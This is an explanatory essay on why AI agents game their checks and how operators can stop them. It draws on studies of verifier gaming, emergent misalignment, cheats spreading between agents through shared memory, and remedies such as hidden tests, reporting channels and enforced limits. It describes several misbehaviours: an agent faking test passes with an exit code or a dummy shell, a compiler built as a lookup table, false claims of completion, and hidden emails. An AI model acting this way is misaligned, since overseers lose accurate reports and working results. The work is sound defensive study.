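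Individual rewards don't always encourage copying. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), agents in a simulated rescue earned individual rewards that researchers derived from a language model's rankings of game situations. An agent lost reward if it did nothing special while its teammate made significant progress. The rankings were based on progress in the game, whereas Park's monitor often rewarded messages and code that only looked good.

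#### Why the theory and the result can both hold

In theory, counterfactual credit should not fix a wrong test, yet it nearly closed the gap Park measured. One reason is that the theory concerns the best policy under a reward, whereas Park measured policies after 240 training steps. The monitor gave the team with counterfactual credit only 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the team with a shared reward. Policies that gamed the monitor more therefore still scored higher, but the counterfactual team had not learned them. Longer or stronger training might have led it to them, though its gap was still shrinking when Park stopped.

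Park's rule also differed from a pure difference reward because it multiplied the counterfactual score by another measure, which compared the team's reward with that of its other attempts at the same problem. Unlike subtracting a constant, multiplying by something that depends on the agent's action can change its best choice. Taken literally, the formula reinforces an agent that lowered the score in a worse-than-average attempt, because two negative numbers have a positive product.

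The subtracted score may also depend on the agent's action. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that subtracting the reward a team would have earned without an agent doesn't change the average direction of learning, provided that the subtracted reward doesn't depend on what the agent did. Park replaced one agent's messages and kept the others' fixed. But later messages in a chat respond to earlier ones, so the fixed messages may still reflect the ones Park replaced.

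Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. Across all conditions, the monitor gave failing programs 0.61 on average and working programs 0.73. If those averages applied to every team, a team with pass rate $p$ would have a gap of

$$0.73p + 0.61(1-p) - p = 0.61 - 0.88p.$$

This is 0.08 at a pass rate of 0.60 and 0.19 at 0.48. About half of the difference between counterfactual credit and the per-agent grade would therefore appear simply because one team solved more problems, even if neither team had become better at getting the monitor's approval. The theory allows for this because clearer credit can help agents learn any real skill the monitor rewards.

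Park's probes don't establish how the teams gamed the monitor. Replacing one trained agent with the untrained model hardly changed the monitor's score, which Park interprets as a sign of little free riding. But replacing an agent that contributed nothing would also leave the score unchanged. The project used one pair of models, one kind of task and only 50 test problems, and it has not been repeated with a stronger monitor. The results are good evidence that credit rules can change how much a team games a weak monitor within a fixed amount of training, but they can't show that these rules make the best policy under that monitor any more honest.

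## Do deployed agents game for the same reasons as agents in training?

Park's teams learned from the monitor's score throughout their training, but a worker in the olive-oil pipeline doesn't learn from the script that checks its links. Reinforcement learning theory describes how rewards change a policy, so it can't directly explain what an agent does once its policy is fixed.

When a deployed agent games a task, the cause must be the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusted), the text the agent reads, or both. That text includes its instructions, tool outputs and messages from other agents.

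Deployed agents may take shortcuts because they learned to exploit weak checks, because they learned while training as subagents to go along with other agents, or because they are inferring from the text what their user wants. A single shortcut can have more than one of these causes.

### A habit learned from weak checks

Developers train reasoning models on problems that a program can grade, such as mathematics and code. A model that learns to fool the program may keep doing so after training, just as an agent that learned to leave the work to others under a shared reward might continue to do so.

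In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) looked for such a habit using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and states which trains go east, and the model has to find the rule. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. A model can also answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", which only repeats the examples. A checker that compares only the trains' directions accepts both answers.

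To tell the rule from the list, the researchers reran each answer on a copy of the puzzle with renamed trains. The rule still worked, but the list failed because it named trains that no longer existed. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle but failed on the copy.

Models with this kind of training, from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, took shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which hadn't had it, took none on the same puzzles. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easiest levels and 458 on the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule by saying that a train goes east if it has any one of several cars, chosen to cover every eastbound train.

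These models differ in more than their training, so the comparison can't show that training caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two identical models with the same procedure, one against each checker. Partway through, the model trained against the weak checker began to score better on that checker than on the stricter one, and the gap kept growing. The gap stayed near zero for the other model. This is good evidence that training against a weak checker can produce the shortcut, at least for one kind of puzzle. It doesn't prove that GPT-5 learned the shortcut this way, because the researchers could see only GPT-5's answers.

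A comparison of two related models gives weaker support. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of V3 with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this comparison suggestive and warns against pooling such rates across different kinds of exploit.

#### How far the habit reaches

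A model that learns to fool unit tests may also behave differently on other tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own coding environments then misbehaved on unrelated tests.

Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Like Anthropic, they first taught some models about the hacks through about 70,000 invented documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts. They then trained the models on programming problems where three hacks worked. One hack ended the test program early with a code that signals success.

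Hacking was easy to produce, though the two GPT-OSS models did not learn it from the documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One Olmo model misbehaved in 65 percent of trials on a test named "frame colleague", but in only 4 percent on a test of whether it would disrupt monitoring. Golechha and colleagues had no access to Claude or to Anthropic's training environments, so their result does not refute the original finding, though it limits how far that finding generalises.

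Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and used a wider range of hackable tasks, mostly in software. GPT-OSS 120b learned several tricks, such as replacing the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. After training, it and a second model, Kimi K2.5, hacked more often on tasks they had never seen. But they often tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, and showed almost no misbehaviour on tests without an obvious reward. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a slight drive to use them, but concede that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more general.

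If the toolkit account is right, a learned habit of gaming should show up most where a pipeline's checks resemble those used in training. Coding agents that face unit tests should therefore be more likely to game their checks than the editor's researchers, who face a script that looks for links.

Instructions given during training don't reliably prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* trained models under prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to forbidding them, and the prohibitions only delayed and reduced hacking. One small model still recognised the methods as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. When Yudelson and Ivanov introduced a strongly worded ban halfway through training, hacking dropped for a while, then returned.

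### Lessons from work as a subagent

Training as a subagent might explain why an agent accepts an unfamiliar agent's assignment or adopts its method. A habit of fooling tests can't explain this by itself, because fooling a test doesn't involve another agent. A developer who wants a model to work well under an orchestrator can reward it for following instructions and staying within its part of the job, as *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) proposes. In such training, almost every message from another agent would be a proper assignment or a useful result. The developer wants the model to learn to obey its orchestrator, but the model could equally learn to comply with any agent and copy whatever works.

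The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. In the ExploitGym incident, agents accepted work from a coordinator with no authority over them, and one researcher noted that the agents had some training in collaborating with others. The way pipelines deliver messages could add to the effect. Each message a model receives has a role, such as user or tool, and *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) points out that agents often instruct one another through the same role as a human user.

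An experiment from Meta and Duke shows that an agent can cheat simply by following another agent's plan. The planner was a coding agent that had learned to hack, and it gave its plans to coders that had not. The hack was usually a settings file that makes the test program report failures as passes. Llama-3.3-70B, which had almost never copied this hack from example code, used it on 16 percent of problems when it had one attempt to carry out the plan, and on 41 percent when both agents could revise their work after seeing the test results. It never used the hack when the planner was honest.

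Copying and obeying also seem to be separate tendencies. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the hack from example code far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but when each had one attempt to carry out a hacking planner's plan, Opus 4.7 used the hack on 6.4 percent of problems and Sonnet 4.6 on 10.2 percent. The experiment doesn't show that agents learned an over-general lesson, though, because a coder is supposed to follow its planner, and the hypothesis is about agents that follow a peer when they have no reason to.

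#### Deference without subagent training

Models may defer to peers even before instruction tuning. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly on their own, then showed them three other models all arguing for the same wrong answer. They compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions, which have learned only to predict the next word. In 10 of 12 comparisons on matched questions, the base version gave in at least as often. Instruction tuning seems to have slightly reduced the deference, whereas we would expect an increase if it were the source.

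The role of the message also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the wrong answer on 76 percent of questions when its peers' arguments arrived as a user message, and on 98 percent when the same arguments arrived as tool output. If models followed their peers because they mistook them for users, the user message should have had the stronger effect. An agent in a pipeline usually reads a colleague's file through a tool, so it may trust the file as it would a search result or a calculator. Anthropic has made the related observation that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they have to deal with long-lived peers.

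The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered factual questions, so the results may not apply to a large model that a peer invites to cheat. But they make it plausible that models learn deference from human writing. Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist quoted in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, says AI agents are copying the dynamics of human conversation when they respond differently to higher status.

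#### A test of the hypothesis

A developer could test the hypothesis by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one as a subagent under an orchestrator and the other alone. Both would then work beside a scripted peer with no authority over them. In different runs, the peer would suggest a cheat, suggest an honest method, or make a request that can't affect the score, such as renaming a file.

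| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The subagent copy goes along with all three more often | Training taught it to comply with peers in general |
| It adopts more cheats and honest methods, but ignores the renaming request | It learned to use whatever a peer shows to work |
| It adopts only more cheats | It learned about scoring, and the peer merely supplied a method |
| The two copies behave alike | Any deference comes from elsewhere, such as human writing |

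The developer should also repeat each request under the orchestrator's name. A copy that learned what the developer intended would obey the orchestrator but treat the same request from a peer as a suggestion.

### Inference about what is wanted

A deployed agent may have neither habit and still cheat. Instructions are incomplete, so an agent has to work out what its user would accept, and it may take a test, a quota or a colleague's accepted work as evidence. Vaid found that agents copied a cheat more readily when it was labeled "accepted", which fits this explanation.

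Even sensible reasoning from such evidence can go wrong. Suppose that an agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its user would accept a shortcut. It then sees that the system has accepted a colleague's shortcut, which it considers ten times as likely if the user is content with shortcuts. The odds become

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 10 \approx 0.53,$$

or a probability of about 34 percent. A second accepted shortcut raises it to 84 percent if the agent treats the two as independent. But if the second colleague copied the first, and a script accepted both, the second case adds almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but an agent reading a shared folder often can't tell how many separate judgements lie behind what it sees.

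Faulty tests can mislead an agent in the same way. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases as feedback on their code, without letting them change the tests. Even the latest models tested often changed correct code to satisfy a wrong test. The paper calls this in-context reward hacking because it happens without any change to the model's parameters. Some of these models may have changed their code because they believed the test was correct.

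How a cheat is presented also affects whether other agents adopt it. In a second part of the Meta and Duke study, agents revised their code after failing a test and could refer to ten examples of a teammate's code. Two of the teammates used the hack that ends the test program early. When the examples came from the teammate that had learned this hack in training, Llama-3.3-70B never adopted it and GPT-5.5 adopted it in 3.9 percent of cases. When they came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 38.1 and 29 percent. Gemini was six steps down a chain in which comments justifying the hack had become more common and persuasive. The code may have differed in other ways, but Llama and GPT-5.5 had the same parameters in both conditions, so the difference in adoption must come from what they read.

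#### Eight settings outside training

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on gaming without a reward. Their eight settings include the invented summary and the sales quota.

| Setting | The job | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help customers and give each one a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
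| Data entry | Complete several tasks, one with an empty file | Making up an answer to the empty task |
| Email assistant | Mark each email as one to read or ignore | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a rival Slack assistant |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale |
| Easy coding | Write a program, with one faulty test | Passing every test, including the faulty one |
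| Hard coding | The same, with harder problems | The same |
| Revealed score | Answer a multiple-choice question | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Reward or good conduct | Choose between two actions | Choosing the improper action because it earns more reward |

Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. On average, gaming was most common in the easy coding, revealed-score and sales settings. All these models are at least a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

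Training was the clearest cause they found. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and gaming rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 percent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from text written by models trained this way. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. This pattern fits learned coding tricks better than a general drive for reward. Part of the rise reflects greater ability, though, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to game it.

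Reasoning effort had a weaker effect. Every model gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of the six the difference was within the margin of error. In the sales setting, the Claude models gamed less when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed more. The results suggest that more reasoning can lead a model either to find a shortcut or to reconsider one.

The researchers also told the models not to use the exploit in each setting. Gaming of the sales quota fell almost to zero, as we would expect if the models had been unsure what the user would accept. Gaming fell much less in the coding settings, where training had raised it most, so a habit learned in training seems the better explanation there. The contrast isn't decisive, because a clear order can also suppress a habit.

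Two other settings are harder to interpret. When a prompt includes a statement that the grader favours a wrong answer, the model may choose that answer to score well or because it takes the statement as a hint about what the user wants. In the customer service setting, the model had instructions to mention the link in its final message, so leaving it out only for angry customers is hard to explain as a guess about what the user wants.

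Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of training's effect came from rewarding particular exploits and how much from a general style of reasoning. Companies don't publish their training environments, and most of the leading models showed only a summary of their reasoning, or none.

### What carries over from reinforcement learning

The proxy gap is the same in deployment as in training, because it depends on the check and the true goal, not on whether an agent is learning. A script that accepts dead links will score an invented source too highly whether its result is used to train a model or to approve an article for publication.

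Pressure to optimise also continues after deployment, in other forms. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to push a system towards a higher score: changing its parameters, selecting among its outputs, and revising the prompts or memory it reads. A deployed pipeline can do the last two without training a model.

An orchestrator that sends work back until it passes is selecting. Suppose that each attempt passes honestly with probability $a$, passes by a cheat with probability $e$, and otherwise fails. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted work that is a cheat is

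$$\frac{e}{a+e}.$$

If 10 percent of attempts succeed honestly ($a = 0.10$) and 2 percent are cheats ($e = 0.02$), cheats make up 17 percent of the work the orchestrator accepts. If the task is impossible, $a$ is zero and all accepted work is a cheat. This can happen even if the worker has no drive towards the score, because the orchestrator keeps requesting attempts until it accepts one.

An orchestrator that selects the best of eight attempts can make any given output at most eight times as common as it is in a single attempt, and it can't return something the model never produced. Training doesn't have this limit, so it can make a behaviour routine even if it was once so rare that nobody would have seen it.

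A system can also pick up a shortcut through its prompt. Wahi describes a system that revised its own prompt to satisfy a language-model judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, and the share of explanations it approved rose from 23.1 to 80 percent, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. As in training, the system improved on the proxy without getting closer to the true goal, but here the shortcut is a few lines of text that a person can read.

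### What is new in pipelines

A worker in a pipeline can misunderstand its goal, whereas a reinforcement learner can't misread its reward, which is a number. The worker gets its goal in ordinary language, often from an orchestrator that has already interpreted someone else's request. For example, "Find a source for every figure" could mean reading each source or just adding a link to each figure. An agent that only adds links may be exploiting the wording or may have misunderstood it, and its output is the same either way.

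Deployed agents can also learn shortcuts from their peers. The boat in CoastRunners had to discover the lagoon exploit through many attempts, whereas a worker agent can read about a shortcut once and use it on its next task. Agents trained together by reinforcement learning can exploit one another's behaviour, but they don't usually receive a written explanation of how an exploit works and a justification for using it.

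Memory kept between runs can change the pipeline's behaviour while its models stay the same. In the shared-memory experiment from Meta and Duke, a hacking agent and an honest one solved the same new task in each round, then recorded their programs and test results in a memory the honest agent could consult later. Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 adopted the hack most, though neither received a reward. Wahi notes that people can inspect text stored in memory and restore an earlier version, which is hard to do with a habit stored in a model's parameters. Wahi also notes that a small change to that text can have large effects on behaviour. In the editor's pipeline, one note saying that the script accepts any link could affect every later article until someone deletes the note.

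## What reduces the shortcuts, and what does each remedy cost?

Deleting that note would stop one shortcut from reaching later articles, but the script would still accept any link, and another worker could discover this. The editor has to change the tasks and the checks. Developers who train their own teams can also change how agents earn credit, as Park did with counterfactual credit, but most people who run a pipeline use models someone else trained.

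| Remedy | Fault it addresses | In the olive-oil pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| An accepted way to report an impossible task | No honest attempt can pass | The script accepts "source not available" |
| Held-out tests | The check looks only for an output | Workers don't know which links a checker will open |
| Provenance records and fuller handoffs | Files in the shared folder have no history | Each note comes with a log of the pages its author opened |
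| Verifiers that start from the original materials | The verifier sees the worker's answer first | The fact-checker gets the sources, not the researchers' notes |
| Limits that software enforces | Agents can ignore an instruction or satisfy it in name only | The orchestrator cannot publish until every figure has a check on record |
| Removal of rejected cheats | The shared record shows other workers how to cheat | Rejected notes leave the shared folder |

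### A way to report an impossible task

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems that had correct solutions but faulty checkers. Some agents had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority. Others had a policy document that banned changing the test files or writing expected answers into the code. Each condition had 360 runs.

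| What the agent had | Runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| One sentence against gaming in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Policy document | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy document | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped gaming, and only two, both Gemini models, continued. Gemini 3.5 Flash gamed more than it did at baseline when it had only the tool or only the policy.

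Agents could always have mentioned the fault in their submitted answers. They expressed concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44 percent of all runs, but did so in their answers in only 12 percent, so many had apparently noticed a problem and not reported it. The same situation arose in ExploitGym. According to OpenAI figures cited by Gomez, 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the discussion on the agents' message board.

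Combining the tool and the policy had no measurable effect on how often agents solved the problems or on the cost of running them, but someone has to read the reports. At the rate Gomez gives, agents filed about 95 reports in that condition, which had 66 fewer gamed runs than the baseline. Of the 154 reports filed across the experiment, 153 named the actual fault.

The experiment doesn't show that a reporting tool alone would do this much, because the tool's description also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming. Gomez left out six models that gamed too rarely at the start, and the sample of nine problems was small.

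An agent could misuse the tool to save effort by declaring a hard task impossible. Gomez found no sign of this: Gemini 3.1 Pro filed reports in 53 percent of runs with both the tool and the policy, but it solved as many problems as before, and the runs with reports were longer. Agents that compete with one another may be less honest. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. Agents also can't report errors they don't recognize. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) found that agents asked for help less often as confident errors became more common.

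### Tests the workers never see

A worker that cannot see a test has to do the work well enough to pass whatever the test turns out to be. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used this idea to measure gaming on 30 programming tasks, which ranged from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. The hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would, and added no new requirements. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of hidden ones, the reward hacking gap is

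$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}.$$

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so only the hidden tests distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was larger for smaller models and grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in code (the paper gives both figures), though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

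In the most blatant case, an agent assigned to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing one, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program chose between attempts using only visible scores, so it kept the lookup table.

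Deliberate cheats like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Some of the gap therefore comes from a lack of skill or guidance, so $\Delta$ is better read as how far the visible score overstates the program's quality than as a rate of cheating.

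Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests to measure gaming, not to prevent it. An operator who rejects work that fails them would keep the lookup table out of the product, but the agent might still have written it. For short programs, having a language model read the code may take less effort. Zhao and colleagues note that language-model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did in an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie. Reading the code becomes less practical when it is tens of thousands of lines long.

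Hidden tests take time to write (SpecBench averages 93 per task, compared with 59 visible ones), and workers lose feedback they could have learned from. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. But it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, so publishing more tests won't necessarily close the gap.

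A hidden test also stops being hidden if agents can keep trying it. Suppose a cheat has a 5 percent chance of slipping past on each attempt. After ten attempts its chance is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The operator should limit attempts and avoid telling a worker exactly which test it failed, but this makes a faulty hidden test harder to discover. In two of Gomez's nine problems, a known defect appeared only in the hidden tests, so an agent could detect it only by working out the right answer on its own.

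In the olive-oil pipeline, the hidden test could check a random sample of links. Opening five of an article's 20 links would cut the editor's checking by three-quarters. The checker would catch a worker that invented four of the links 72 percent of the time, but would catch a worker that invented one only 25 percent of the time.

### Records and handoffs

A handoff should let the next agent check the work without trusting the agent that did it. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, gives an example of a receipt for a worker to attach to its output. It records whether the work is complete, what the worker concluded, where the evidence is, which commands the worker ran and what questions remain open. A script can reject a receipt with no evidence before another model uses tokens on the work. A partial result is acceptable if the receipt lists what is missing. The slides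 also recommend passing on the original file instead of a summary, because links, qualifications and open questions are the first things lost when agents summarise one another's work.

An agent's status line deserves the least trust. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers removed a tool that an agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine deployments, the share of false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, although the task was no closer to being finished. The researchers made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but pipelines routinely hand unfinished steps to other systems.

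The list of commands has the same weakness if the worker writes it, because an agent that invents a price can also invent the search that found it. A record written by the software that runs the agent's tools is more reliable. *Truthgate* (2026) follows this principle by checking coding agents against a record they cannot edit. It points out that common coding benchmarks run their tests on the files the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* recommends logs that agents can add to but not overwrite, so that nobody can rewrite an earlier failure as a success, though it did not test this separately.

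Logs like these are easy to keep but take time to read. They also record only what an agent does, so an agent that opens a page and ignores it produces the same entry as one that reads it.

### Rewarding agents for using evidence

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method intended to close that gap. The paper studies research agents trained with rewards for correct formatting and correct answers. Such an agent can make the expected searches and then answer without relying on the results, a behavior the paper calls tool-call hacking.

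Their method gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each search, the agent must declare whether the results were useful and, if so, cite the passages it means to use. One reward depends on whether the citations are valid. Another tests whether the declaration depends on the passages themselves. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent gives to "useful" after reading the real results. If it had declared them useful, the training program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures the new probability $q'$. The reward is then

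$$R = q - q'.$$

An agent whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.2 earns a reward of 0.7, while one that would have written "useful" regardless earns nothing. If the agent declared the results useless, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent for becoming more confident. A third reward depends on whether a judge model finds that the evidence supports the final answer. As the agent improves, a reward for correct answers replaces the judge's reward.

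A judge model scored the trained agent 4 to 11 points higher in accuracy than an agent with the same tools and ordinary rewards on each of seven question sets. The ordinary agent used web search for 94.6 percent of its tool calls. When Ma and colleagues replaced search results with the word "content", the ordinary agent went on reasoning as though it had found something, while the trained agent marked the result unhelpful and tried another tool. They say this pattern was consistent but give no rate, so the accuracy scores are firmer evidence. However, those scores don't directly measure reliance on sources.

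The reward for sensitivity also has a loophole. The inserted passages need not be true, so the agent is rewarded for becoming confident in relevant, plausible text. It learns to notice what a passage is about, but not whether the passage is true. A worker trained this way might still accept a convincing false note from another agent.

Ma and colleagues trained single agents, using a model with 7 billion parameters on 32 specialised processors. Someone who rents a commercial model can't do this training but can use the same test. If the editor swaps a source for an unrelated page and the fact-checker still approves the figure, the fact-checker didn't use the source.

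### Verifiers that start from the original materials

A reviewer in a fresh conversation has no earlier decisions to defend, but that helps only if its evidence is also separate. The UT Austin slides recommend giving the reviewer the change without the builder's explanation. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* tested the related question of whether a better judge can make up for not seeing the facts.

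In its experiment, an agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from features of the site such as page size and the number of steps. After each of six edits, a gatekeeper decided whether to keep the change. The experiment tested three kinds of gatekeeper, with three runs of each.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | Sign-ups at the end |
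|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and the edit | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% by definition | 113.0 |

All the runs began at 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement every time, so the first gatekeeper accepted every change. The stronger gatekeeper model was more critical, but it still accepted 40 percent of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5 percent of the helpful ones. It approved a new section at the top of the page, judging it likely to help, and sign-ups fell by 23.

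In a second task, the site had to meet five written requirements that the judge could check from the files. The same judge accepted no unhelpful changes, while 50 percent of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were unhelpful. The judge's failures on the first task therefore seem to come from missing information, not poor reasoning. A fact-checker that sees only a draft and its author's explanation is like the judge in the first task, and giving it the sources makes it like the judge in the second.

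This was a small pilot with one agent model, and its designers chose how the simulator responded to each feature. They also changed a definition from the original plan, which counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. By that measure, all three gatekeepers would have scored zero, because every unhelpful change accepted in the first task made things worse. The new definition is more sensible, and they disclosed the revision in the paper, but they did not test the hypothesis as first written.

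External checks take a lot of work to build because each service needs its own. The one in this experiment would also reject harmless maintenance and changes that must make things worse before they improve. It could also be gamed. When an agent removed the email confirmation step, the simulator counted more sign-ups. The judge had objected to such a change because it would only add unverified accounts, and its assessment was arguably better than the simulator's.

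### Limits that software enforces

An instruction works only if the agent follows it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software projects, some of which needed programs that were missing. Telling the agents not to make substitutes for them reduced fabrication but did not prevent it.

In Gomez's results, 15 of the 19 cases that remained with the reporting tool and the policy in place involved changing the test files. Making those files read-only would have prevented those changes, although some agents might have written the expected answers into their code instead.

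Making the test files read-only could have prevented agents from repairing faulty tests, leaving somebody else to do it. Agents changed a test file in 95 runs across the main conditions, and 70 of those runs also ended with a correct solution. Gomez counts these 70 as gaming because the study's definition covers any change to a test file, but some of the changes may have been sensible repairs.

Operators can check that a limit works before relying on it. In the sign-up experiment, the simulator ran on a separate network. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that they could fetch a secret string from the simulator and that the agent could not. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every edit.

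Even a working limit covers only what its designer specified. PyBot's agents, for example, satisfied an enforced approval rule by trading approvals. Limits also remove useful abilities. Blocking the web would have kept OpenAI's agents off DseWiki, but it would stop the olive-oil researchers from doing their job. Capable agents may also break through a limit, as the ExploitGym agents did, so the most dangerous tools need more than one barrier.

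### What to leave in the shared record

If a rejected cheat stays in the shared folder, other agents can learn from it. Vaid found that a third of agents cheated after seeing one. The simplest remedy is to move rejected cheats to an archive that only the operator can read. Vaid suggests testing this in future research, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

Keeping cheats out of the record would have drawbacks. Someone would have to recognise each cheat first, and honest workers would lose a warning about a method that failed. Agents could also pass the method on through chat. Even a record with no cheats in it can lead agents to cheat. When Vaid's agents saw that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none of those that started with an empty record.

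Warnings in the record can also reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, one cheater in the record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One honest warning cut this to 12, and two cut it to 2. In networks of 256 agents, 12 percent cheated after three rounds with warnings, against 30 percent without them. The timing of warnings mattered more than their number. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 percent cheated if the system had already accepted it.

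Isolating the workers would stop cheats, warnings and useful findings from spreading between them. Each worker would have to find out for itself that a report is behind a paywall, and several workers would run the same search. Isolation is the right choice for getting two independent estimates of the price rise, but for the rest of the article it loses much of the benefit of using several agents.

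Operators can instead delay sharing. Workers keep drafts private, and only work that passes a hidden check enters the shared folder, which follows Vaid's advice to label work accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings go to everyone at once. The growth formula from the Meta and Duke researchers shows what this might achieve. If the check stops a share $d$ of cheats and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of honest work, the growth factor $\mathcal{R}$ becomes

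$$\mathcal{R}' = \mathcal{R}\,\frac{1-d}{1-f}.$$

In the earlier example, cheating spread because $\mathcal{R}$ was 1.25. A check that stops 80 percent of cheats and rejects 10 percent of honest work lowers $\mathcal{R}$ to 0.28, so cheating fades. A check that stops half of the cheats and rejects half of the honest work leaves $\mathcal{R}$ at 1.25, so cheating still spreads.

Starting a new conversation may also help. In Vaid's test of a second problem, agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation were far more likely to cheat again. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent).

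### Repairing the fact-checker

The editor's fact-checker has been passing drafts it hasn't checked. Its specification allows this because the orchestrator looks only for the word "pass". The fix changes what the checker receives, what it must return and what counts as finished.

| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | "Make sure the article is accurate." | "For each figure in the draft, find the same figure in its source." |
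| Materials | The draft, the researchers' notes and their explanations | The draft and its links; the checker cannot open the notes |
| Output | "Pass", or a list of errors | One row per figure, with a passage copied from the source and "match", "mismatch" or "could not check" |
| If a source won't open | Nothing | "Could not check" is an acceptable answer. List what you tried. |
| Budget | None | 60,000 tokens; mark any unfinished rows "could not check" |
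| Acceptance | The orchestrator finds the word "pass" | A script confirms that every figure has a row, that the tool log shows the page opened, and that the passage appears in a saved copy of the page |
| Publication | After "pass" | Only if every row is a match; mismatches go back to the researcher and unchecked figures go to the editor |

Suppose a draft has 20 figures. Eighteen are right, one is last year's harvest presented as this year's, and one cites a report behind a paywall. The old checker could approve the draft because it found it convincing, but the new one has to return a row for each figure. It should mark the harvest figure as a mismatch. For the paywalled source, the editor decides whether to buy the report or cut the figure.

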